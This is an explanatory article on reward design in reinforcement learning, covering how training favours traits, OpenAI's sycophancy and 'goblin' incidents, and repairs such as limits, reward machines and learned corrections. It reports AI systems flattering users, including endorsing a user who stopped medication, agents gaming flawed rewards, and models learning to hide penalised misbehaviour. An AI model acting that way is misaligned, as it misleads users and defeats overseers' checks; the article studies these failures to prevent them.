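Reading samples is the easiest way to catch a fault that no metric covers. Reading one page of output would have revealed the reversed sign. The method works best during training and on the samples with the highest rewards, where a loophole is most likely to appear.

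Designers should also record the results. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, propose a document that records which measures the designers considered, why they chose each part of the reward and when to revise the record. An engineer who wants to delete the step cost in the corridor would then know that it counteracts the hint.

### Measuring which traits training favours

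The six tests treat training as a black box between the reward and the finished agent. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) examines the training process to find out why some of a model's traits become more common and which training pressures cause this. Apollo Research studies AI systems that might deceive people, and its researchers wrote the paper with colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. They call their framework *trait selection decomposition*.

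The method is meant to quantify arguments that have mostly been verbal. For example, Redwood Research uses a diagram of causes and effects to reason about a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model. The diagram helps show which habits could be reinforced, but a designer also needs to know how strongly. Apollo Research reports that the decomposition held up in experiments across several training pipelines and models. But researchers have to choose a trait before they can measure the pressure on it, so the method can't detect pressure on a trait nobody has thought of. After measuring the pressure, they still have to find a way to remove it.

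Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, a separate preprint from Cambridge, work out the arithmetic for a single training update. Let s be a score for how strongly an answer shows a trait, and let ω be the answer's probability after the update divided by its probability before. If the trait can be read from the text alone, the change in its average level is

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

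where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when answers with the trait tend to gain probability. This is part of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. A second part is needed only if the same answer can get a different score after the update, as can happen when researchers measure the trait from the model's internal activity.

Suppose half of a model's answers follow a hint in the question, and 80% of these are correct, compared with 20% of the others. If an update multiplies the probability of correct answers by 1.1 and that of wrong ones by 0.9, the share that follows the hint rises to 0.5 × (0.8 × 1.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.53, although the reward function has no term for following hints. If no answer followed the hint, the update could not reinforce doing so. For the same reason, a loophole stays hidden until an agent happens to find it.

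Soubki and colleagues tested this on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, using multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question included another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. They varied how often the suggestions were right, from 10% to 90%, and then tested each model with wrong suggestions. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one. With four options, a suggestion that is right half the time is correct twice as often as a random guess, so a model that struggles with arithmetic earns more reward by copying it. Copying was rewarded because of the training questions, not because of an error in the reward, and a designer could have found this by changing how often the suggestions were right.

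The covariance closely matched the measured rise in hint-following, but the equation is true by definition, so the match mainly shows that the researchers sampled enough answers to estimate the covariance well. The equation also requires the model's probabilities after the update, so it can only describe changes that have already happened. The covariance alone doesn't identify which reward term is responsible. A designer could investigate this by measuring hint-following in runs with one term removed.

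## Faults found only after release in language models

Chatbot developers run tests like these before they release a new version, but a faulty reward can still get through. OpenAI has explained two such cases in ChatGPT. An update in April 2025 made ChatGPT flatter its users, and from late 2025 it mentioned goblins more and more often in its answers. Nobody outside the company can rerun the training to check its explanations. Evidence from journalists and researchers supports some parts of OpenAI's account and complicates others.

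### Thumbs up for flattery

The first case involved GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company builds an update. Staff test many small training changes separately, combine them into one model and evaluate it before release. The training includes reinforcement learning with several reward terms, based on whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users.

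For the April update, OpenAI added a reward term based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. These ratings are informative because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also included fresher data and changes to how the model uses memory.

Users sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, or flattery and undeserved agreement. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone.

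OpenAI gives no weights, but an invented example shows how this can happen in a weighted sum. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan, and a frank answer scores 0.3 higher than a flattering one. Three changes each shift the difference by 0.12 towards the flattering answer. The frank answer still scores 0.18 higher after any one change and 0.06 higher after any two. After all three, the flattering answer scores 0.06 higher.

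Before release, this version generally scored well on OpenAI's standard sets of questions, which cover maths, coding, chat and personality. OpenAI also ran an *A/B test*, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. Four of them said that users in the A/B test preferred this version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

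The only warning came from what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which staff chatted with the model and some said that it felt slightly off. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, so the company had to weigh favourable numbers against a subjective complaint, and it released the update.

The two accounts differ on how vague that complaint was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy.

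OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and users complained right away. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". In a more worrying exchange cited by Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for speaking their truth. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model's replies had also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

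On Sunday, OpenAI changed the *system prompt*, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday, it began to restore an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

Teams at OpenAI reviewed the parts of the update to find the cause. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, they concluded that the training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI was more cautious in public, calling its explanation an "early assessment". Neither its short first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, nor its more detailed one mentions retraining the model without the reward term based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to test this explanation.

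The thumbs term may not have been the whole cause. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, said in a remark quoted by Georgetown Law that the update originally launched with a system message that had unintended effects, so some of the flattery may have come from those instructions. The version that OpenAI restored, which dated from late March, was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had this problem. OpenAI did not restore an older version because it would have lost gains in maths, science and coding.

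Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. Most of these conversations probably involved other versions, because the April update was in use for only a few days.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release checks and to let bad behaviour block a release even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight when it uses feedback. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2025) saw no easy fix and thought a full solution would require deeper changes to training. Three months after the update, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification of them.

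Another remedy was to let users choose between several personalities, because a single default can't suit hundreds of millions of people. The goblins came from training one of these personalities.

### A reward for being nerdy

The system prompt for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality told the model to be playful and wise and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that the company used a reward term to encourage this style, without realising that the term gave particularly high rewards to metaphors with creatures in them.

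After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the investigators to include them. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. No evaluation score had dropped and no training measurement had jumped, and OpenAI didn't find the increases especially alarming at the time.

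Users saw phrases such as "sensible little goblin" and "because ovens are filthy little goblins" (Mother Jones, *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins*, 2026). Mentions of the creatures became even more common when GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026. Gizmodo reported that some users complained of seeing "goblin" in "almost every conversation", but these complaints don't show how common the word was overall.

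OpenAI's first clue to the cause was that mentions of "goblin" were concentrated in Nerdy answers, which made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions. Nerdy answers averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The Nerdy reward scored the answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI doesn't report how much higher.

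This explained the goblins in Nerdy answers, but a third of the mentions were in other answers. So OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, although the reward applied only with the prompt.

A proportional rise in the use of "goblin" can be easy to miss outside the Nerdy setting and still add many uses of the word there. Suppose that before training, "goblin" appears 78 times in 10,000 Nerdy answers and once in 10,000 others, and that training triples both rates. The rate outside Nerdy is still only 3 in 10,000. But if 975,000 of a million answers are not Nerdy, those answers contain about 293 uses of the word, compared with 585 in the Nerdy answers. OpenAI observed the same two-to-one split.

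### How the goblins got out

The same network generates the answers under every system prompt, so an update that makes "goblin" more likely after the Nerdy prompt can also make it more likely after other prompts, unless something in the training prevents this.

The habit could also spread through training data. Developers often save a model's answers and train a model to imitate them, a step known as *supervised fine-tuning*. If the rewarded answers contain a verbal habit, the saved ones may contain it too, and a model trained on them can learn the habit without the reward.

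OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and later found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons too. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though OpenAI never released GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality. That fits the explanation about training data, though OpenAI hasn't reported how much each route contributed.

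Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), working outside the company, studied this kind of spread in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They trained two small language models to work the word "goblin" into their answers under one system prompt, then tested them under others. When Llama-3.1-8B was trained with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned goblins in 60.1% of answers under that prompt and 50.5% under the others. The habit spread much less after training with a prompt for a playful mentor, when the rate was 61.9 percentage points higher under that prompt than under the others.

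To explain the difference, Zhao and colleagues measured how far each of 15 prompts shifted the model's internal activity from its state without a system prompt. They did this for four habits, including sycophancy. Habits tended to spread less when the shift was larger, with an average correlation of 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other. A habit learned in the model's ordinary state seems to become part of its general behavior.

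Earlier training also affected how far a habit spread. In one experiment, the models first learned to mention goblins with no system prompt, and then learned sycophancy under a particular prompt. Sycophancy under that prompt and under others differed by 7.4 points, compared with 20.7 without the goblin training. A verbal habit in general training data might therefore help later, unrelated habits spread to other prompts.

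These models learned by imitation rather than from a reward, so the results can't confirm what happened in OpenAI's reinforcement learning. They make it plausible that a playful prompt confines a habit fairly well at first, but that the habit spreads much further once it gets into the data for ordinary answers.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward term that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to avoid goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query" (Engadget, *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, 2026). The instruction suppresses the habit without removing it from the model. OpenAI also published a command that deletes the instruction, for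 users who want the habit back.

### Which tests would have caught them

The two faults called for different tests:

| Test before release | Would it catch the flattery? | Would it catch the goblins? |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on maths, coding and chat | No | No |
| Asking users which version they like | No, users liked it | Probably not |
| Reading or chatting for a few hours | Yes, and some testers noticed | Possibly, but easy to dismiss |
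| Asking the same question with and without a user's false belief | Yes | No |
| Comparing word counts with the previous version | Only if it used stock phrases | Yes |

The A/B test couldn't catch the flattery because it measured nearly the same thing as the added reward, which was whether users liked an answer at the time. In its review of research on chatbots' habits, *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments by Cheng and colleagues with 2,405 participants. Advice that validated participants' behaviour made them less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict, but they preferred and trusted the assistants that gave it.

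OpenAI's question sets probably missed the problem for a different reason. In a study described in the same review, Ibrahim and colleagues trained five language models to sound warmer. The models' error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and they affirmed false beliefs more often, especially when a user expressed sadness. Their scores on standard benchmarks didn't fall. Neither study examined the April update, but they show that a model with this kind of fault can pass both kinds of test.

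A test for sycophancy has to separate agreement with the user from ordinary mistakes. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as a tendency to endorse a user's false belief when the prompt reveals it, and excludes errors that the model makes anyway. A tester can therefore ask each question twice, once neutrally and once in a way that suggests the user believes a false claim. If the model endorses false claims 5% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second, the 25-point difference is due to sycophancy. OpenAI would have had to run this test on the final model, because each change had looked harmless on its own.

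Such a test was feasible in April 2025, since Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. Anthropic now publishes results from an automated audit that scores models from 1 to 10, where lower is better. In September 2026, it reported an average of 1.60 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.77 for Claude Opus 5, with about 4,000 investigations of each. Anthropic produced these figures itself, and they don't measure how often users encounter flattery.

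A reader can recognize sycophancy from a single answer, but not the overuse of a word such as "goblin". Suppose the word appears in 1 in 1,000 answers, and its use then rises by 175%, to 2.75 in 1,000. Someone who reads 200 answers from the new version has a 58% chance of seeing no goblins at all. A program that searches 100,000 answers from each version would find about 100 in the old one and 275 in the new one. It should compare every word, because nobody would have thought to put "goblin" on a list of words to check. It should also test ordinary prompts separately from those that use special personalities, to show whether a habit has spread. Somebody then has to read the results in context, because legitimate uses of words such as "frog" can also look suspicious.

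Researchers have found that penalising visible signs of misbehaviour in training can teach a model to hide the signs and keep misbehaving. A developer who penalises a list of telltale words could therefore hide the fault without fixing it. This would be a bigger problem for flattery than for goblins, since a model can endorse a bad decision without using the usual words of praise. The flattery of April 2025 was so obvious that users noticed it within a weekend, but Georgetown Law reports a warning from AI experts that sycophancy may become more skilful and harder to detect.

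## Repairing a reward without adding another term

When a fault shows up in testing or use, designers usually penalise the bad behaviour, and the penalty can cause a new fault. Suppose the coffee robot has 100 steps for each trip. A delivery takes 60 steps and earns it 10 points, while a crash ends the trip and loses it 1 point.

| What the designer sees | Patch | What the patch makes worthwhile |
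|---|---|---|
| The robot dawdles | −0.1 per step | Crashing after five steps (−1.5) instead of running out of time (−10) |
| The robot drives into walls | −20 for a crash instead of −1 | Staying parked (−10), if it would otherwise crash halfway on more than about half of its trips |
| The robot stays parked | +0.5 for each step in motion | Driving in circles (+40) instead of delivering (+34) |

After three patches the reward is worse than the original, because even a perfect driver now earns more by circling. The designer could have stopped after the first row by cutting the step penalty to 0.01, which removes the incentive to crash.

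Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give one reason why patches backfire. A bonus can lead an agent to prolong an episode to collect more of it, and a penalty can lead the agent to end the episode early, so replacing one with the other may only exchange one fault for another. Verma went through a similar cycle with the search agent, where the terms added for good searching ended up outweighing the reward for correct answers.

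Designers have four main alternatives to another hand-written term. They can set a limit, specify a sequence of events, treat the written reward as uncertain evidence, or learn a correction from people's judgements.

### Setting a limit instead of a weight

A weight sets a rate of exchange, such as how much jerkiness is worth one more delivery. Designers often have a level in mind instead, such as a maximum amount of jerkiness per shift. *Constrained reinforcement learning* lets them state it directly. The agent maximises its expected task return J_R subject to

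J_C ≤ d

where J_C is the expected total of some cost and d is the limit. The most common method trains the agent on the task reward minus λ times the cost, and adjusts λ, the *multiplier*, as training goes on:

new λ = max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

The step size η sets how fast the multiplier changes. The multiplier rises while the agent breaks the limit and falls while the agent is inside it.

The coffee robot can drive briskly (6 cups, jerkiness 30), drive gently (4 cups, jerkiness 5) or stay parked. Each cup earns 10. Suppose the limit on jerkiness is 10 per shift, η is 0.05, and the robot finds the best policy for the current multiplier before each update:

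| Update | Multiplier before | Return, brisk | Return, gentle | Jerkiness of the better policy | Multiplier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 30 | 0 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 30 | 35 | 5 | 1.00 − 0.05 × 5 = 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 37.5 | 36.25 | 30 | 0.75 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.75 |

The robot then drives gently for four rounds, until the multiplier is back at 0.75, and briskly for one. This cycle repeats forever. The average jerkiness is exactly 10, so the limit holds on average, but the robot still drives briskly in one round out of five. If the designer sets the limit at 5 instead, the multiplier rises to 1.25 and stays there, and the robot always drives gently.

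The method found a suitable weight without a search, but the designer still had to choose the limit, and 10 was slightly too loose. Mixing the two styles delivers 3.8 full cups per shift, while gentle driving delivers 4.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned penalty for breaking the limit, and warns that training can oscillate, as it does here. The agent keeps breaking the limit if the penalty reacts too slowly, and becomes overcautious if it reacts too strongly.

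### What limits achieve in practice

Roy and colleagues tested how hard it is to find good weights by hand. Their simulated game character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and having energy left 99% of the time. They tried seven weights for each requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. With only the marker requirement, many of the weights worked well. With two requirements, 2 of 49 combinations produced an agent that met both and did the task well. With three requirements, none of the 343 combinations produced an agent that met all three and did the task well.

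Roy and colleagues then replaced the weights with limits on how often each event may happen. A designer can write "on lava at most 1% of the time" without knowing the scale of the reward. With one limit at a time, the agents learned to do the task within the limit. With five limits at once, the agent met all of them but failed the task entirely, a fault similar to the parked robot's. Roy and colleagues fixed this by also requiring the agent to reach the goal in 99% of episodes. The agent then met every limit and completed the task. However, it trained for 10 million steps, while the runs in the search for weights had only 3 million, so the comparison somewhat favours the limits.

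A limit the agent cannot meet can also destabilize training. When Roy and colleagues told an agent never to touch the ground, the multiplier grew without bound and training collapsed. They prevented this by scaling the multipliers and the weight of the task reward so that they always sum to 1.

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen et al., 2026) adds limits to GRPO, the algorithm that compares groups of answers. The researchers trained a language model, which also takes images as input, to plan a car's path in recorded traffic scenes. The reward covered progress and comfort, and the limits required the car to avoid at-fault collisions, stay on the drivable area and drive in the right direction, each in 99% of scenes. The overall score for a scene runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 if the car breaks a safety rule.

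| Training | No at-fault collision | Stays on drivable area | Progress | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3% | 78.9% | 0.836 | 0.651 |
| Fixed equal weights | 90.8% | 66.1% | 0.954 | 0.490 |
| Fixed weights chosen from earlier behaviour | 93.2% | 76.5% | 0.890 | 0.623 |
| Limits | 95.7% | 92.8% | 0.796 | 0.774 |

Both sets of fixed weights made the car faster and less safe than before, while the limits made it slower and safer. But the car clearly missed two of the three targets, and in a harder set of artificial scenes it avoided at-fault collisions only 85.3% of the time. So a 99% target in the training code is not evidence that the finished system meets it.

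The same method worked on school maths problems. Girgis and colleagues rewarded brevity and set constraints on correctness and format. Their largest model answered 88.7% of problems correctly, compared with 76.8% for a method with fixed weights, though its answers were twice as long. Li and colleagues had seen models collapse into guessing when the constraint was on the share of short answers, so the choice of which property to constrain seems to matter.

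Girgis and colleagues also had to normalise each term separately. When they combined the terms before normalising, the effective size of every multiplier changed, and the largest model's accuracy fell to 73.1%.

Some methods enforce limits by shrinking the whole reward when the agent breaks one. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) warns that this shrinks penalties as well. Suppose a step earns 2 for the task and loses 6 for effort, for a total of −4. If breaking a limit halves the total to −2, the agent gains by breaking it. The paper avoids this by writing every term as a reward that can't go below zero.

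### A limit on the wrong thing

A limit works as intended only if the limited quantity is measured accurately. If the coffee robot's sensor reports half the true jerkiness, a limit of 10 allows 20. The robot can then drive briskly on three shifts out of five, even though the training log shows the limit holding exactly.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a small test of this. A robot must put four piles of dirt in a bin, and a cheap sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty. The robot can also cover dirt with a rug, which the sensor reads as clean. An agent trained on the sensor's count covered two piles and put none in the bin.

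Osei then charged the agent for each covered pile and for dirt it was still carrying at the end. These are the only two ways to satisfy the sensor without using the bin, so in every episode

piles gone from the sensor's view = piles in the bin + cost

Capping this cost would therefore guarantee a minimum number of piles in the bin. With a cap of 1, at least two piles are in the bin when the sensor reports three gone. The trained agent achieved this with a fixed penalty instead of a true cap and some help from demonstrations. But a limit on the number of dirty cells the sensor detects would have let the agent use the rugs to hide dirt. The equation also holds only because Osei knew both ways of hiding dirt in advance, and a third would make it false. The experiment used one room layout.

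Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give two more reasons to prefer limits to weights. Weights take longer to tune, and in one example it took seven full training runs to find the weight that made half of a neural network's connections zero. Weights also make it easy to relax a requirement without anyone noticing. Lowering a safety weight can look like routine tuning, while changing a limit from 1% to 3% is obvious to anyone who reads the specification. Ramirez and colleagues accept weights for soft preferences that have no required level, and they concede that a model that meets a limit in training may not meet it on new data.

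### Specifying the order of events

Some requirements concern the order in which things happen, which is awkward to express as a sum. Logic can state them exactly. For the coffee robot, the designer might write

F(coffee ∧ F desk) ∧ G ¬vase

where F means "at some point from now on", G means "at every step", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The robot must pick up coffee and afterwards reach the desk, and it must never break the vase.

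A *reward machine* turns such a rule into rewards. It is a small diagram of states, and the reward depends on the machine's current state and the event that happens next:

| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Picks up coffee | Carrying | 0 |
| Carrying | Reaches the desk | Finished | 10 |
| Waiting or carrying | Breaks the vase | Failed | 0 |

Any other event leaves the state unchanged and gives no reward. "Finished" and "failed" end the episode. The agent also needs to observe the machine's state, because reaching the desk is useful only after it has picked up the coffee.

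The earlier penalty of 1 failed to protect the vase when the detour was too long. Under the reward machine, breaking the vase ends the episode with no reward, so any detour is better, however long.

The machine can still contain errors:

- **A missing event.** It protects the vase and ignores the cat.
- **A faulty detector.** If the program registers "picks up coffee" when the robot lifts an empty cup, the robot can earn 10 without bringing any coffee.
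- **A rule that inaction satisfies.** "Deliver every cup you pick up" is true of a robot that never picks one up.
- **An impossible rule.** If the vase blocks the only route, breaking it and waiting for ever both return 0, so the robot has no reason to spare it.
- **An unnecessary order.** If the rule requires the robot to visit one desk before another, it can't take a shorter route that visits them the other way round.
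- **A loop that pays.** Suppose the designer adds 1 for picking up coffee and an arrow back to "waiting" when the robot puts the cup down. The robot can then pick up and put down the same cup for ever.

The last error is the same as in the bicycle example, where the agent could collect reward repeatedly by riding in circles. Potential-based shaping over the reward machine's states fixes it. A model checker can find contradictions and loops that give repeated reward before training starts, but it can't find what the designer forgot to specify, such as the cat.

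Designers can also use a specification to restrict what an agent may do while it learns. *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (2023) adds a supervisor that keeps the agent's behaviour within the specification where possible. The supervisor also rules out the best policy unless the specification meets an exact condition, which the paper gives.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

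Limits and reward machines both require the designer to name what matters. *Inverse reward design*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, is meant to handle things the designer never thought of. The agent treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, given the setting where the designer expected to use it.

In the paper's example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target across dirt and grass. Her reward gives 1 for the target, 0.1 for each dirt cell and −0.2 for each grass cell. After release, the robot encounters lava, which was not on any training map.

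The method assumes that a designer tends to write rewards that work well in training:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the true return of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training, and β sets how competent the agent assumes the designer to be. The agent inverts this formula to infer which true rewards are likely given the written one.

A reward that kept the robot on dirt would have served Alice badly if she liked grass, so the agent considers it unlikely that she does. But the training maps contain no lava, so the value of lava has no effect on V. A true reward that gives lava −5 explains Alice's choice exactly as well as one that gives it 0 or +5, so if the agent considered all three equally likely before seeing her choice, it still does.

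Suppose the direct route to the target crosses three dirt cells and one lava cell, and the other route crosses three dirt cells and two grass cells:

| True value of lava | Direct route | Route over grass |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | −3.7 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| +5 | 6.3 | 0.9 |
| Average | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Worst case | −3.7 | 0.9 |

A robot that takes the written reward literally assigns lava a reward of 0 and drives across it. A robot that is unsure about lava's reward but maximises the average over the possible rewards also drives across it. Uncertainty protects the robot only if it also plans cautiously, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have it choose the route with the highest worst-case reward, which is the one over grass.

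"Inverse Reward Design" also tested a form of reward hacking. The robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but after release one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognised, because the reward Alice designed gave it no evidence that either sensor could be trusted alone.

The robot's caution also makes it go round the unknown cell when the cell contains a pot of gold worth 5, so it earns 5.4 less than it could have. How cautious it is depends on the reference point it compares each route with. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the starting position, a very uncertain robot tended to stay there. Comparing each route with typical behaviour in training worked best in their tests. They expect that a robot will eventually do better by asking the designer about the unknown terrain.

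In simulations, cautious robots entered lava less often than literal ones, even when the program had no category for lava and the robots had to recognise it as unfamiliar from 50 measurements. The robots did much worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes labelled lava as the target.

The tests used small grid maps and faulty rewards that the researchers generated themselves. The method also assumes that the behaviour the written reward produced in training was what the designer wanted, so it offers little help if the reward was already wrong there. It would treat the coffee robot's circling, which the +0.5 for motion caused, as evidence that the designer wanted it to circle.

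### Learning a correction from comparisons

For a reward that fails in training, a designer can show people what the agent does and ask whether they like it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* automates this with a method called *preference-based reward repair*. It keeps the written reward and learns a correction g:

repaired reward = written reward + g

The correction is itself an added term, but a neural network learns it from data, so nobody has to guess a formula or a weight. The method also needs a *reference policy*, such as a simple rule or an older system, which doesn't have to be good. Each round has four steps:

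1. Train an agent on the current reward.
2. Record episodes from this agent and from the reference policy.
3. Ask a person which episode in each pair is better.
4. Fit g to all the answers so far, and start again.

The comparisons alone don't determine g. Suppose the written reward gives brisk driving 60 and gentle driving 40, but a person prefers gentle driving. The correction could add 25 to gentle driving or subtract 25 from brisk driving. Either way, gentle driving scores 5 points higher, and the usual formula for predicting choices, 1/(1 + e^(−difference)), gives a 99.3% chance that the person prefers it.

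The method favours taking reward away from the rejected episode, because reward hacking usually comes from rewarding something too much. It also keeps the correction g near zero on episodes that the written reward already ranked correctly. Both preferences fade over the rounds, so enough evidence can override them. Without these preferences, training was less stable, and the correction wrongly rewarded some of the reference policy's mistakes.

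The paper proves that if the agent's policy is the same in two successive rounds, it does at least as well on the true objective as the reference policy. Roughly, the person has by then compared the two policies, and the repaired reward must agree with the answers. Since the agent's policy is the best one under the repaired reward, the person can't have preferred the reference policy. The proof assumes error-free answers about every pair of episodes and an agent that finds the best policy each time. The guarantee is also weak when the reference policy is poor. A separate theorem limits the total shortfall during learning, but it applies to a version of the method with extra exploration, which the experiments didn't use.

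Three of the four test tasks came from Pan and colleagues' experiments. In the traffic task the written reward again measured average speed, and in the pandemic task it again left out political cost, so strict rules continued even when infections were low. The insulin task reversed their setup, in which cost was the true objective. Here the true objective was the patient's health, which seems more sensible, and the written reward prioritized cost. In the fourth task, a small grid world, the agent was supposed to water tomatoes but could earn the written reward by standing at a sprinkler that made them all look watered.

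The experiments compared repair with five other methods, including learning a reward from scratch. After two rounds of corrections, repair did much better than all of them on three tasks and matched the best on the traffic task. By the end, it matched or beat every other method on all four tasks, and its agents did better than the reference policy on each. It remained competitive even when the reference policy was randomly initialised.

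However, a program chose between the episodes, using the true reward with some random error. People would find this much harder, since an insulin episode has 5,760 steps. Each result is also an average of only three runs.

The repaired insulin reward also had a hidden fault. When the researchers trained agents on it for longer than they had during the repair, the patient's health eventually got worse again. This did not happen with the traffic and pandemic rewards. A learned correction therefore needs to be tested like a hand-written reward, by training a stronger agent on it and checking the results.

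### Matching the repair to the fault

The right repair depends on what is wrong, so the designer has to find the cause first.

| Fault | Repair to try first | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong weight | A limit, if the requirement has a definite level | The limit may be impossible, too loose or badly measured |
| A missing requirement | State it as a limit or a forbidden event | The designer may forget another one |
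| A loophole | A correction learned from comparisons | A stronger agent may find a new loophole |
| A new environment | Inverse reward design with cautious planning | The agent also avoids harmless or valuable things |

A weight between two soft preferences, such as speed and comfort, has no natural limit, so it is better chosen by asking people to compare outcomes, as in the methods for choosing weights on paper.

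If the reward omits a requirement, such as keeping the vase intact, the correct repair is to add something to the reward. If the designer can see that the behaviour is bad but can't say what is missing, comparisons may help, as they did when the pandemic reward omitted political cost. General penalties on side effects are meant for requirements that nobody has noticed, but a penalty with a badly chosen baseline can make behaviour worse.

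Some loopholes have simpler repairs. A reward machine can give a reward for each target only once, which would stop a boat from endlessly collecting the same three targets. If a model neglects correctness to get an easier reward, such as one for brevity, gating that reward on correctness removes the incentive without new data.

Caution is needed in a new environment only until someone has examined it. Once the designer knows that the red cells are lava, their missing reward value is just another missing requirement, and the designer can forbid the robot to enter them.
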